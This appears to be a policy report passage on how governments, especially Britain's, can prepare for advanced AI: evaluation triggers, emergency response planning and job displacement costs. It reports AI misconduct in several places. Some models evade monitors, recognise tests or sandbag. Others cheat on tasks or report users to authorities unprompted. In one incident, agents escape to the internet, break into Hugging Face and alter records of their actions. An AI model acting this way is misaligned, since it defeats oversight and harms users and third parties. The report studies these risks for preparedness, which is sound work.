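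A president can still learn of a danger from a secret test, but nobody outside the government can tell whether a model has met a trigger for action. The same problem affects the administration's voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which officials finalised in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Congress could give the federal AI security centre a firmer footing by establishing it in law and authorising its funding. A House committee approved a bill to do this in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

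In the defence act passed in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up its own body, an AI Futures Steering Committee, by April 2026. The committee is supposed to consider how more advanced AI, including AGI, might develop and what the military should do about it. Such a committee can prepare plans, but it needs test results from elsewhere to know when to use them.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with plans to grow to about 30 staff. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 calculations to assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the government. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Training computation is easy to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to capability every year. If better algorithms cut the computation needed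 for a given result to a third each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, by 2029 a company could use one twenty-seventh of the computation to match a model that just met the threshold in 2026, and the rule would not apply.

None of these bodies mainly monitors the labour market. In June 2026, Britain created one that does, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). The Treasury and the technology department run it jointly, and it has absorbed the technology department's Future of Work Unit. The announcement gave no budget or staff numbers. The institute studies productivity, jobs and growth but does not set policy.

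More than 20 large companies, including BT and Accenture, have agreed to give the British government data on how they use AI at work, and the institute also gets data on skills and vacancies from LinkedIn. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to share what they learn about AI use in Britain. These data could reveal changes in AI adoption well before they appear in national statistics. But companies that volunteer may not be typical, and a company that is hiring fewer beginners has little reason to draw attention to it. Tax records cover nearly all employees, so the institute's talks with the tax authority about using them may matter more than the company agreements.

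### Seeing models before the public does

Testing a model before release shows a government what cheaper models will soon be able to do. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers observe that foreign and freely downloadable models acquire a capability soon after a frontier model demonstrates it. They wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington.

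OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American centre test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in 2026, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The companies benefit too. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that government testers had found weaknesses in the defences that stop users from tricking their models into giving dangerous help.

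Voluntary access could still end when a government needs it most. Egan and colleagues describe how a company that looks for problems can appear more dangerous than its rivals. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4, when prompted to take initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by its users to the police or journalists. Other companies' models sometimes did the same in similar tests. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, in case the results exposed the company to lawsuits or regulation.

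The European Union relies less on companies' goodwill. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models on the EU market, require access to test them, and fine companies that refuse. Using these powers also requires staff, and Egan and colleagues count more than 100 experts at the Commission's AI Office.

In late 2026 two American companies also let in outside assessors, on different terms. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential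 information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's staff at Anthropic can investigate any problem they find, which matters when nobody knows in advance where the danger is. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise, and if one assessor makes a mistake, another looking at related evidence may catch it. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas both AI companies chose their assessors and set the terms.

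Redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's assessment of its research are the larger problem for a government, because it cannot tie action to evidence it hasn't seen. The British government could ask both companies to send the unredacted reports to the AI Security Institute, which already handles commercial secrets.

### The CNAS proposals

Egan and colleagues want the American government to get better at seeing and understanding new AI capabilities (situational awareness) and at changing policy quickly in response (policy agility).

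One proposal to improve awareness is to make the American testing centre the government's lead on AI risks and raise its budget to $59.2 million a year. Other countries' spending supports the increase. In 2024 the United States committed about $10 million to its institute, while Canada announced $36 million, the EU $55 million and Britain $135 million, although some of these sums covered several years. Pay was another obstacle, since the best-paid role in the centre's evaluation budget paid $164,000, while OpenAI offered up to $370,000 plus shares for similar work.

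They also want legal protection for employees of AI companies who report dangers, because existing laws mainly protect people who report crimes. They want a plan ready to make testing and disclosure compulsory if voluntary sharing breaks down. One possible basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. Critics said he had overextended a defence law by using it for peacetime regulation, and President Trump ended the requirement in January 2025. The act's main powers lapsed that September. A government that plans to rely on a legal power should therefore check every year that the power is still in force.

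Their case for agility begins with the fact that American rules typically take two to three years from proposal to completion. Even the AI Action Plan, which the president ordered in January 2025, took 180 days, while the time horizon of the best models nearly tripled. Congress can act much faster in an emergency. It passed the CARES Act, its main economic response to COVID-19, slightly over a week after negotiations began.

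Policy playbooks written before an emergency would list the powers available for each kind of danger and the people officials must notify. The president's science office and the National Security Council would lead a working group to keep the playbooks current and report to Congress every quarter. Congress could also set triggers for more detailed reports.

These are sensible preparations, and most would cost little if progress turned out slow. But if a trigger produces only a report, Congress still has to decide what to do, which is the slow part. Playbooks also go out of date. Egan and colleagues point out that the government published its national plan for cyber incidents in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years.

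A year later, the American government has done little of what they proposed for the centre. The centre's budget is still $10 million, and the new Super Intelligence Force puts the head of the intelligence services in charge of coordination instead of the two offices they suggested. That may help connect test results with secret intelligence about foreign AI, but it makes open reporting less likely.

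### Writing a trigger that officials can use

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained one way to agree on action in advance. A company or government promises that if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, it will delay the model unless specified protections are in place. People who disagree about whether the danger will ever arise can still agree on the promise, because it requires little if the danger never arises.

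At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set such thresholds for themselves, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cyber capability, and the AI Security Institute judged that its own test supported the rating. A public body can therefore check whether a model has reached a company's threshold, but the company still decides what to do about it.

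A government that wants to write its own trigger has to settle five things. The example here is invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How often a model breaks into a simulated government network that has staff defending it |
| Threshold | At least 5 successes in 10 attempts, with up to £10,000 of computing for each |
| Owner | The head of the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Agreed action | Within seven days, every department disconnects the systems it has not yet repaired, or explains in writing why it will not |
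| Expiry date | 12 months after ministers agree to it |

The spending limit on a test can change its result. In July the AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the institute's hardest network had a median cost of $168, so with a limit of $100 per attempt, the institute would have recorded at least half of them as failures.

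The expiry date forces officials to replace an indicator that has stopped being useful. A trigger tied to the institute's first test network would have gone off in April 2026 and given no further information as models improved. But ministers might use the expiry date to let an inconvenient trigger lapse, so the trigger's owner should have to publish a replacement or a reason for not having one.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the action. The AI Security Institute's directors warned that clear evidence may come late, so officials can act on weak, early evidence when the action is cheap and easy to undo, such as calling in extra staff. They can demand stronger evidence before closing a service or stopping a company from releasing a model.

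In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists invited about 80 people from government, industry and research to discuss warning signs. According to the summary in the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), signs such as AI automating research or working alone for long periods are preferable to scores on academic tests. Participants also suggested watching for increased bioweapons activity. That indicator measures the danger itself, but by the time it rises, somebody may already be building a weapon.

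### Disputed thresholds and models that can tell they are being tested

Some thresholds that sound precise are hard to measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse would act when AI automates half the labour of machine learning researchers, and Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar figure. At Anthropic, AI writes most of the approved code, but in August it completed only about a quarter of research and development work with just high-level supervision. The company seems to have passed the threshold months ago by the first measure, but to be only about halfway there by the second.

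People can agree on a measure and still dispute the result. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. A trigger set at 53 hours would have gone off under one counting rule but not another. The people who write a trigger should therefore decide how to count cheating before they see any results, so that they can't choose the rule for the answer it gives.

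Another solution is to act when testers cannot rule out that a model has passed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons. This rule is good when the protections impose little burden, but it would be a poor way to decide when to close benefit websites, because testers can almost never rule a capability out completely.

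It is even harder to rule out dangers when a model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising evaluations, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Such a model might behave better in a test than in real use, or deliberately fail a task it could do.

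A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some tests much more than others. A verified success, such as a break-in that testers confirm by checking the network, is strong evidence of a capability. A failure is only weak evidence that the capability is missing, because the model may have failed on purpose. Tests of honesty or obedience are the least reliable, because a model might behave well only because it recognises the test. To assess these traits, governments need records of how models behave in ordinary use, including incident reports from companies and their customers.

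### When a trigger goes off and nothing happens

Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should use automatic triggers. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They argue that thresholds are hard to choose in advance, that people dispute their importance once AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would instead use indicators to guide regular reviews.

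The past milestones are weak evidence for this view, since no government had promised to do anything when AI passed a law exam. The point about unforeseen circumstances is stronger. If a trigger had required every department to close its websites, it might have cut off benefit claimants because of a danger that affected only the tax office.

American health policy is a better test because the law did specify an action. Since 2003, the president has had to propose a remedy if the trustees of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, warn two years in a row that general taxation will soon pay for more than 45 per cent of its costs. Congress must then consider the proposal quickly. President George W. Bush sent a proposal in 2008, but the House of Representatives voted to suspend the fast procedure. President Obama sent none in response to later warnings. The trigger had an indicator,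 a threshold, an owner and an action, but ignoring it had no consequences.

The Bank of England follows a more modest rule. When inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its 2 per cent target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank is doing about it. The rule does not dictate interest rates, so the Bank can still respond to circumstances.

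A trigger for AI could work in the same way, requiring its owner either to take the agreed action by a deadline or to publish the reasons for not doing so. This would answer much of the objection to automatic triggers while making the trigger harder to ignore. The Treasury would still need to approve the spending in advance. Otherwise, a department may truthfully say that it could not afford to act.

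## Preparing to respond to an AI emergency

An AI emergency may begin before any trigger has gone off, or come from a danger that nobody was measuring. The government then has to respond with the staff, equipment and legal powers it already has. Britain decides what to keep ready largely by using a register of national risks, which covers AI poorly.

### What a risk register leaves out

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment in which officials estimate how likely and how harmful each danger is. The assessment looks only two to five years ahead and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, leaves out emerging risks that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years.

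That floor is so low that few forecasters would put the likelihood of a serious AI emergency below it. A larger obstacle is that officials must estimate the likelihood of events that have no past record.

Treating AI as a chronic risk leaves a bigger gap, because Cabinet Office (2023) guidance limited the register to discrete events that might need an emergency response. The UK government instead covers AI in a chapter of its separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include a loss of control over AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the existing register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

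Five months later, OpenAI briefly lost control of some of its AI agents. According to Chan and colleagues, the company had assigned about 1,200 agents to work separately on cyber tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. This was far from a national emergency, but it was a discrete event that people had to contain, and a larger version would belong in the register.

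The register does cover some dangers that AI makes worse. The government added seven risks to it in July 2026, including cyber threats, as Defence Online (2026) reported. Much of the response to a cyberattack on a ministry is the same whether or not the attackers used AI. The gap is widest for emergencies in which an AI system acts on its own or somebody uses AI to seize power.

China's written plans go further. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) adds that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to responding to generative AI incidents that September. Listing a danger gives somebody the job of preparing for it, though it does not prove that the country can deal with it.

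Britain could add a similar entry and still repeat the mistake it made before COVID-19. It had planned for influenza and stockpiled antiviral drugs, but in February 2020 the public health agency for England could trace the contacts of only about five new cases a week.

The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that pandemic planning now includes all five routes by which diseases spread. Planners have no such list for AI. If the register described one AI emergency in detail, such as a model escaping from a laboratory, departments might prepare mainly for that one and be less ready for others.

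### Preparing for many emergencies at once

Contact tracing is useful against many diseases, including some that nobody has predicted. Capability-based planning is a way to find abilities like this. Planners write a varied set of scenarios, work out what the government would have to do in each, and prioritize abilities that are needed in many scenarios or essential in the worst ones. "Capability" here means an ability of the government, not of an AI system.

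Defence planners have used the method for decades. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues applied it to four classes of AI emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

Each class of scenario is divided along three axes chosen in advance. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts alone or waits for human approval. Combining them gives eight types of cyberattack. The full library has just under 30 scenarios.

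Choosing the axes before the scenarios makes it harder to fill the library with whatever danger is in the news, but it doesn't remove bias, because different researchers might choose other axes. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team preferred the more severe ones, so the library is a poor guide to how bad a typical AI emergency would be.

The researchers listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. They then rated the capabilities against scenarios in five ways.

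| Rating | What the rater decides | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Whether the emergency creates a need for the capability | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Whether a competent government could improvise it in time | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Whether the response would fail without it | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much it would change the outcome | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm using it would do | 1 to 3 |

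Suppose criminals are using a company's model to attack hospitals, and the government wants the company to switch it off. A shutdown order is applicable here, but ministers may be unable to improvise one if no law lets them give it. The order will be effective only if the criminals have no other model, and it will harm the model's other users, perhaps including the hospitals. Rating effectiveness and harm separately stops a high score for effectiveness from hiding the harm.

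### What the pilot found

Team members rated the capabilities themselves and had time to cover only 13 of the 65, each at most twice. The ratings are informed guesses, because no state has ever faced most of these emergencies.

All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed advance preparation. The shortage was worst for loss of control. In 62 per cent of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the government would need the capability but could not improvise it. The figure was 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. This pattern is plausible even if the exact figures are unreliable, because governments already have agencies for disease and computer security.

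Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all 12 would work only 28 per cent of the time. Adding one more capability to a weak set might therefore achieve very little. This is a reason to spend more on preventing such an emergency, or on limiting what an uncontrolled AI could reach. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates emergencies in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not, where only protection built beforehand would help.

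Coordination within government and between countries is useful in most emergencies but rarely decisive. It ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested, but mobilising institutions would decide the outcome in just 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing a model's deployment would do so in 32 per cent, the highest figure for any capability.

The researchers call their main ranking "no-regret", meaning that a capability helps in an emergency without doing severe harm. This is a weaker standard than being worth the cost whether AI progress is slow or fast. They found that every scenario in their library could occur in at least two of the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*, but only 14 per cent could readily occur in Slow Burn, the future with the slowest progress and adoption. A government confident of slow progress would therefore have much less use for some of these capabilities.

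Britain already has a process that could test its readiness for an AI emergency. The Cabinet Office assesses 23 national response capabilities, and in 2026 it appointed a team to challenge the results for the first time. It tests these capabilities against the reasonable worst cases used in national planning. If those cases include no AI emergency, the assessment will miss the same dangers as the risk register. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its risk methods and may consider several scenarios for each risk from 2027, which would be a good time to add some for AI.

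### An attack on a benefits system

An AI-assisted attack on a benefits system is one of the easier emergencies to plan for, because most of the institutions needed to respond already exist. Somebody should still make several decisions in advance.

The ministry will probably detect the attack itself, as the Department for Work and Pensions did in November. Pylas reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre then helped to investigate. The NCSC leads Britain's defence against cyber threats and grades incidents by severity. Its 2025 review put 204 of 429 incidents in the top three grades, according to POST, Parliament's science research office, so the specialists needed for a serious attack may already be working on others.

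The main difference AI makes is speed. OpenAI's best model took a median of 15.4 hours to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which had no staff defending it. At that speed, an attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish before 9:30 the next morning. The official on duty overnight therefore needs authority to disconnect the system without first reaching a minister.

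The company whose model the attackers are using may also notice signs of the attack. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to tell a government agency about an incident immediately, and within 24 hours at most. A report made after 24 hours could come too late for the first victim, but it would still help other departments.

The next decision is who leads the response. Britain gives each type of emergency to the department that handles the subject day to day. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, defended this arrangement in evidence to the UK Parliament because departments hold the legal powers and oversee the relevant public bodies. If a cyberattack hits only the benefits system, the pensions ministry can look after claimants while the cyber centre advises on the intruders. If the same attackers also reach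 the tax authority and hospitals, COBR, the government's central crisis machinery, has to set priorities among them.

In the WannaCry attack of 2017, malicious software locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. *Breaking the Deadlock on AI Governance*, by the London research institute Chatham House (2026), reports that some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. The attack cost the health service £92 million. The makers of the affected software had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

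A ministry can disconnect its own computers without an emergency law, but it may need one to give orders to other people. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, which the act defines to include disruption to the supply of money. The need for the regulations must also be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The November attack probably would not have qualified, because payments continued, but an attack that stopped payments to millions of people might.

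It is less clear that ministers could act quickly against the AI itself. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which identified powers that the government lacked and proposed new emergency powers and incident reporting. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the technology secretary shut down AI systems that threatened national security or human life (Miller, 2026, *UK Government Proposes Regulatory Changes for AI Systems*).

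A power to close data centres would help only if the attackers' model ran in Britain. Criminals could run a downloaded model on computers abroad, where a British order would have no force. Closing a British data centre might also cut off public services that use it. The government should therefore find out in advance which services use each centre.

Meanwhile, claimants need their money. If the attack damages the system that calculates benefits, the simplest answer is to repeat each person's last payment and correct the errors later, which is much less harmful than paying nobody. Suppose there are 8 million payments a month, and a fifth of them would have changed by an average of £150. Overpayments and underpayments would total £240 million, and the ministry could correct most of them afterwards.

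To repeat previous payments, the ministry needs a recent copy of its payment file that attackers cannot reach, a separate connection to the banks, and legal authority to pay without a fresh assessment. It also needs an older copy, in case the attackers changed people's bank details before anyone noticed the attack. New claimants have no previous payment to repeat, so local offices need a way to pay them an advance.

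Regulations under the 2004 act lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them by then. Ministers can make new ones, so the time limit ensures that Parliament votes but may not end the powers. Ending practical measures, such as repeating old payments, requires a separate decision. The ministry should stop repeating old payments once it has restored its records and checked a sample of new calculations, because errors build up each month the repeats continue.

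### When the AI itself is out of control

Roles are much less clear in an example from Mengesha and colleagues, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The developer or the cloud company would probably notice first, but the developer would have a commercial reason to investigate quietly, and the cloud company might see only an ordinary paying customer. Officials would need to know which agency takes charge and whether it can order the cloud company to stop running the model.

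The researchers suggest that a government could start with two inexpensive steps. It could name a lead institution for each class of AI emergency, and check that it can reach its contacts at AI companies, equipment suppliers and foreign regulators. They found that no British body is responsible for working out what AI emergencies would require across departments. Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI could assign that job.

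As a preventive measure, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Securing the weights makes it harder for criminals to steal a model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. For severe loss-of-control scenarios, this may be more worthwhile than trying to perfect a response that depends on a dozen parts.

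Chatham House researchers compared the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, and concluded that countries respond best when the institutions already exist, the cause is clear and the harm falls on all major powers. They recommend drafting international agreements before a crisis, with parts that governments can adapt to the event. Negotiators drafted an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, years before countries were ready to adopt it in 2016.

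Three cases chosen for their variety cannot establish which conditions make cooperation succeed. The conclusion is also discouraging for cooperation on AI, because if one country's model attacked another country, the two governments would dispute the cause and the harm would be unequal. But a draft agreement and a tested telephone line between governments cost little, and both would be useful even if the theory is wrong.

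### Finding out whether a plan works

Britain recently held Exercise PEGASUS, which the Cabinet Office calls the largest pandemic exercise in British history. It had three main days and involved the national governments, local emergency planners and outside organisations. Its initial findings informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and the full report is due in winter 2026. The report should offer lessons about coordination, although officials would have only hours in a cyberattack to make some decisions that they would have weeks to make in a pandemic.

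In the United States, RAND has run exercises about AI itself. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and recommended a response. The scenario is part of a series RAND designed around acute crises that are also signs of more advanced AI. Exercises like these can reveal disagreements about who should decide, but they cannot show whether engineers can restore a payment system, because nobody has to restore one during the exercise.

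A benefits ministry should test whether its staff can restore payments from a backup. It could switch off a copy of its main system one evening without warning, leave the decisions to whoever is on duty, and time how long staff take to produce a correct payment file. If 200 people took part for three days at £500 a day each, their time would cost £300,000. If the test would save £30 million in a real attack, a 1 per cent chance of such an attack would be enough to justify that cost. The ministry must then fix the faults it finds, which officials often failed to do after Exercise Cygnus.

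### Who controls the emergency powers

Emergency powers over AI could do lasting harm if a government abused them. Chan and colleagues, who support emergency planning, warn that badly designed controls might let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. A minister might also call a model dangerous because it helps journalists or political opponents.

The danger is greatest when the government itself is the threat. Mengesha and colleagues asked what a government acting in good faith would do, which is reasonable for a biological attack. But in some of their concentration-of-power scenarios, the people misusing AI have legal authority to use it. A power to shut down rival AI systems would make those scenarios worse.

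Chatham House wants contingency powers to start automatically under conditions set in advance, with judicial limits and strict transparency. These safeguards would reduce the risk of misuse but not remove it. Automatic activation would stop ministers from inventing an emergency, but it could also impose a harmful shutdown. An independent technical body could instead confirm that the conditions exist and let ministers decide whether to use the powers.

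According to TechRound, Sobel's amendment would give operators notice where possible and let them challenge an order in the High Court. The court would need to hear a challenge within days, because a small AI company might not survive a month's closure. Ordinary users of the model, who also lose from a shutdown, should have some way to be heard.

Refusing to draft emergency powers in advance is also risky, because Parliament may then write them as hurriedly as it passed the Coronavirus Act. Drafting a bill before an emergency gives opponents time to find the dangerous clauses. Mason makes the same argument about war in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, and wants a public debate on the principles behind emergency laws even if the detailed plans stay secret.

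### Planning for an emergency that may never come

Preparing for AI emergencies can help a country even if no catastrophe comes, because limiting the losses from smaller accidents lets it keep more of the benefits of AI. Some people object that the emergencies may never happen. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, answers that smaller AI accidents are already happening and will probably become a normal part of using the technology. Agents have deleted companies' code and leaked sensitive information.

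Suppose one country gains £50 billion a year from AI but loses £20 billion a year to accidents and misuse. A second country starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only £10 billion a year. The second would overtake the first in total net benefit eight years after the first started. If the annual losses were £5 billion and £2 billion instead, it would take 32 years. Jackson's argument is therefore strong if AI accidents become frequent and expensive, but we cannot establish that from news reports of individual failures.

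It also supports some preparations much more than others. A benefits ministry should have a clean copy of the payment file whatever it expects of AI, because the copy would help after a fire, a software fault or an ordinary cyberattack. By contrast, the pilot identified a short list of capabilities that only its most extreme scenarios required, all of which would contain AI by cutting off its computing power, models, deployment or infrastructure. A government would rarely use these powers if progress were slow, and they are the most open to abuse. The case for building them depends on how likely the government thinks fast progress is, and on whether it can write limits that a future government could not easily remove.

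## Preparing workers, welfare and public finances

A government has hours to respond to a cyberattack but usually years to respond to job losses. How many years depends on how fast AI improves and how quickly employers adopt it.

### Why the pace matters as well as the total

Suppose AI eliminates an occupation that employs 1.5 million people, 5 per cent of a workforce of 30 million. If careers last 40 years and the workers' ages are evenly spread, 37,500 of them retire each year. If the occupation disappeared over twenty years, half would retire in that time, so employers who stopped recruiting would have to lay off 750,000, or 37,500 a year. If it disappeared over two years, only 75,000 would retire, and employers would lay off 712,500 a year. Total layoffs would be less than twice as large, but the number of people needing help each year would be nineteen times as large. Those laid off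 would also compete for the same jobs and training places, so many would take longer to find work.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives the same reason for caring about speed. When demand for a skill falls slowly, some people retire and newcomers choose other careers.

Even a slower shock can do lasting damage. Between 2000 and 2007, competition from Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs in the United States. Employment later recovered in most of the affected areas, but almost entirely because new people took jobs there, not because people who had lost jobs found work again. Dynan and colleagues add that much of the policy discussion began after the damage had become entrenched. Job losses from AI would probably be less concentrated in particular towns, which would protect local economies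 but would not make it easier for workers to change occupations, for example from clerk to nurse.

A government has reason to prepare for job losses even if it doesn't expect AGI. Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, thinks AI will probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*. In a workforce of 30 million, that would be an average of 300,000 jobs a year. This is one economist's judgement, and total employment shows no such effect so far.

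### What displacement would cost the budget

When somebody loses a job, the government loses tax and may have to pay benefits. Suppose the two together cost £17,000 a year for each displaced worker. If 5 per cent of 30 million workers lose their jobs and stay out of work, the annual cost is

30 million × 0.05 × £17,000 = £25.5 billion.

The £17,000 figure is illustrative, but British tax rates make it plausible. On a salary of £35,000, the worker and employer together pay about £10,800 a year in income tax and National Insurance. The basic Universal Credit allowance for a single adult is about £5,100 a year, and people with children or rent to pay can receive much more. Others receive nothing because they have savings or a partner who earns.

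Both costs arrive quickly. Employers deduct tax every payday, so the revenue stops when the wages do, and a benefit claim can begin within weeks. If the employer becomes more profitable by using AI, the extra tax on its profits may arrive a year or more later.

According to Dynan and colleagues, US households paid an average of 20.6 per cent of their income in federal tax in 2022, and unemployment insurance generally replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The labour force is about 170 million, so 5 per cent is 8.5 million people. The table uses assumed earnings of $60,000 each and compares people who stay out of work with those who find a job after six months at 80 per cent of their old pay.

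| | No new job | New job after six months |
|---|---|---|
| First year: lost federal tax per worker | $12,360 | $7,416 |
| First year: unemployment benefit per worker | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| First year: total for 8.5 million | $233 billion | $191 billion |
| Second year: lost federal tax per worker | $12,360 | $2,472 |
| Second year: total for 8.5 million | $105 billion | $21 billion |

Re-employment makes little difference to the first year's cost, because most of the benefit has already been paid, but it cuts the second year's cost by four-fifths. A government that expects fast displacement therefore has a strong financial reason to help people back to work, even at lower pay.

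These totals are rough. The 20.6 per cent includes taxes on company profits and on some goods, so it isn't exactly what the government loses when a wage stops. Benefit caps would lower the cost, and the calculation omits state taxes and other welfare programmes. The cost falls in the second year partly because unemployment insurance runs out, which leaves families to bear the loss.

### Why the public finances might still improve

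When AI replaces a worker, somebody still earns an income from what the AI produces. Dynan and colleagues estimated AI's effect on American federal debt in four scenarios, without saying how likely any of them is. In all four, the debt ends up lower than official forecasters expect, which is a rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056.

| Scenario | Extra GDP after 30 years | Fall in number of workers | Debt compared with the official forecast |
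|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains in proportion | 16% | None | 39 points lower |
| Only the richest fifth gain | 16% | None | 49 points lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 16% | 2% | 49 points lower |
| Owners of capital take all the gains | 35% | 6% | 49 points lower |

This is a serious objection to the idea that displacement would bankrupt the state. In the last scenario, AI adds twice as much to annual productivity growth as in the others, but the government gains no more than in the second and third because it taxes capital income lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume an average rate of 15 per cent on the extra capital income, compared with 25.9 per cent on the total income of the richest fifth. If an employer replaced a $60,000 wage with $60,000 of profit, a 15 per cent tax would raise $9,000, nearly three-quarters of the $12,360 in tax lost with the wage.

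The improvement depends on assumptions that might not hold. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and American politicians have rarely allowed that for long. The improvement also depends on job losses happening at a moderate pace, and the estimate for the third scenario omits the extra means-tested benefits for people out of work.

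Countries that import their AI have a further problem. If a British insurer replaces its clerks with an American model, Britain loses the tax on their wages, while much of the profit may go to a company that pays most of its tax elsewhere. So Britain's finance ministry should not assume its budget would improve as America's does in these scenarios.

### Helping people who lose their jobs

Unemployment insurance is the quickest support to expand because it already exists, and officials don't have to decide whether AI caused each job loss. Central banks can't target help in the same way. The economist Anton Korinek argues in slides published by the Bank of England that fiscal policy is better suited than monetary policy, which is blunt, to dealing with disruption in particular parts of the labour market.

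But longer benefits can delay a return to work. Economists have found that people search harder and accept lower wages when their benefits are about to run out. When jobs are scarce, searching harder achieves less, so the case for generous benefits is stronger. Unemployment insurance also excludes many self-employed and gig workers, and it stops once someone finds a job, even if that job pays less than their old one.

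Wage insurance fills that last gap by replacing part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. Until 2022, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme paid half of the difference for up to two years to people aged 50 or over who had lost jobs because of foreign trade. Somebody whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 could receive $10,000 a year, subject to the programme's limits.

The evidence for wage insurance is encouraging. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, which found that eligibility substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. Related research found no notable difference in long-run earnings, so the fear that wage insurance traps people in bad jobs seems exaggerated. But these results come from older workers who lost jobs to trade when other jobs were available, and wage insurance does not help people who cannot find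 work.

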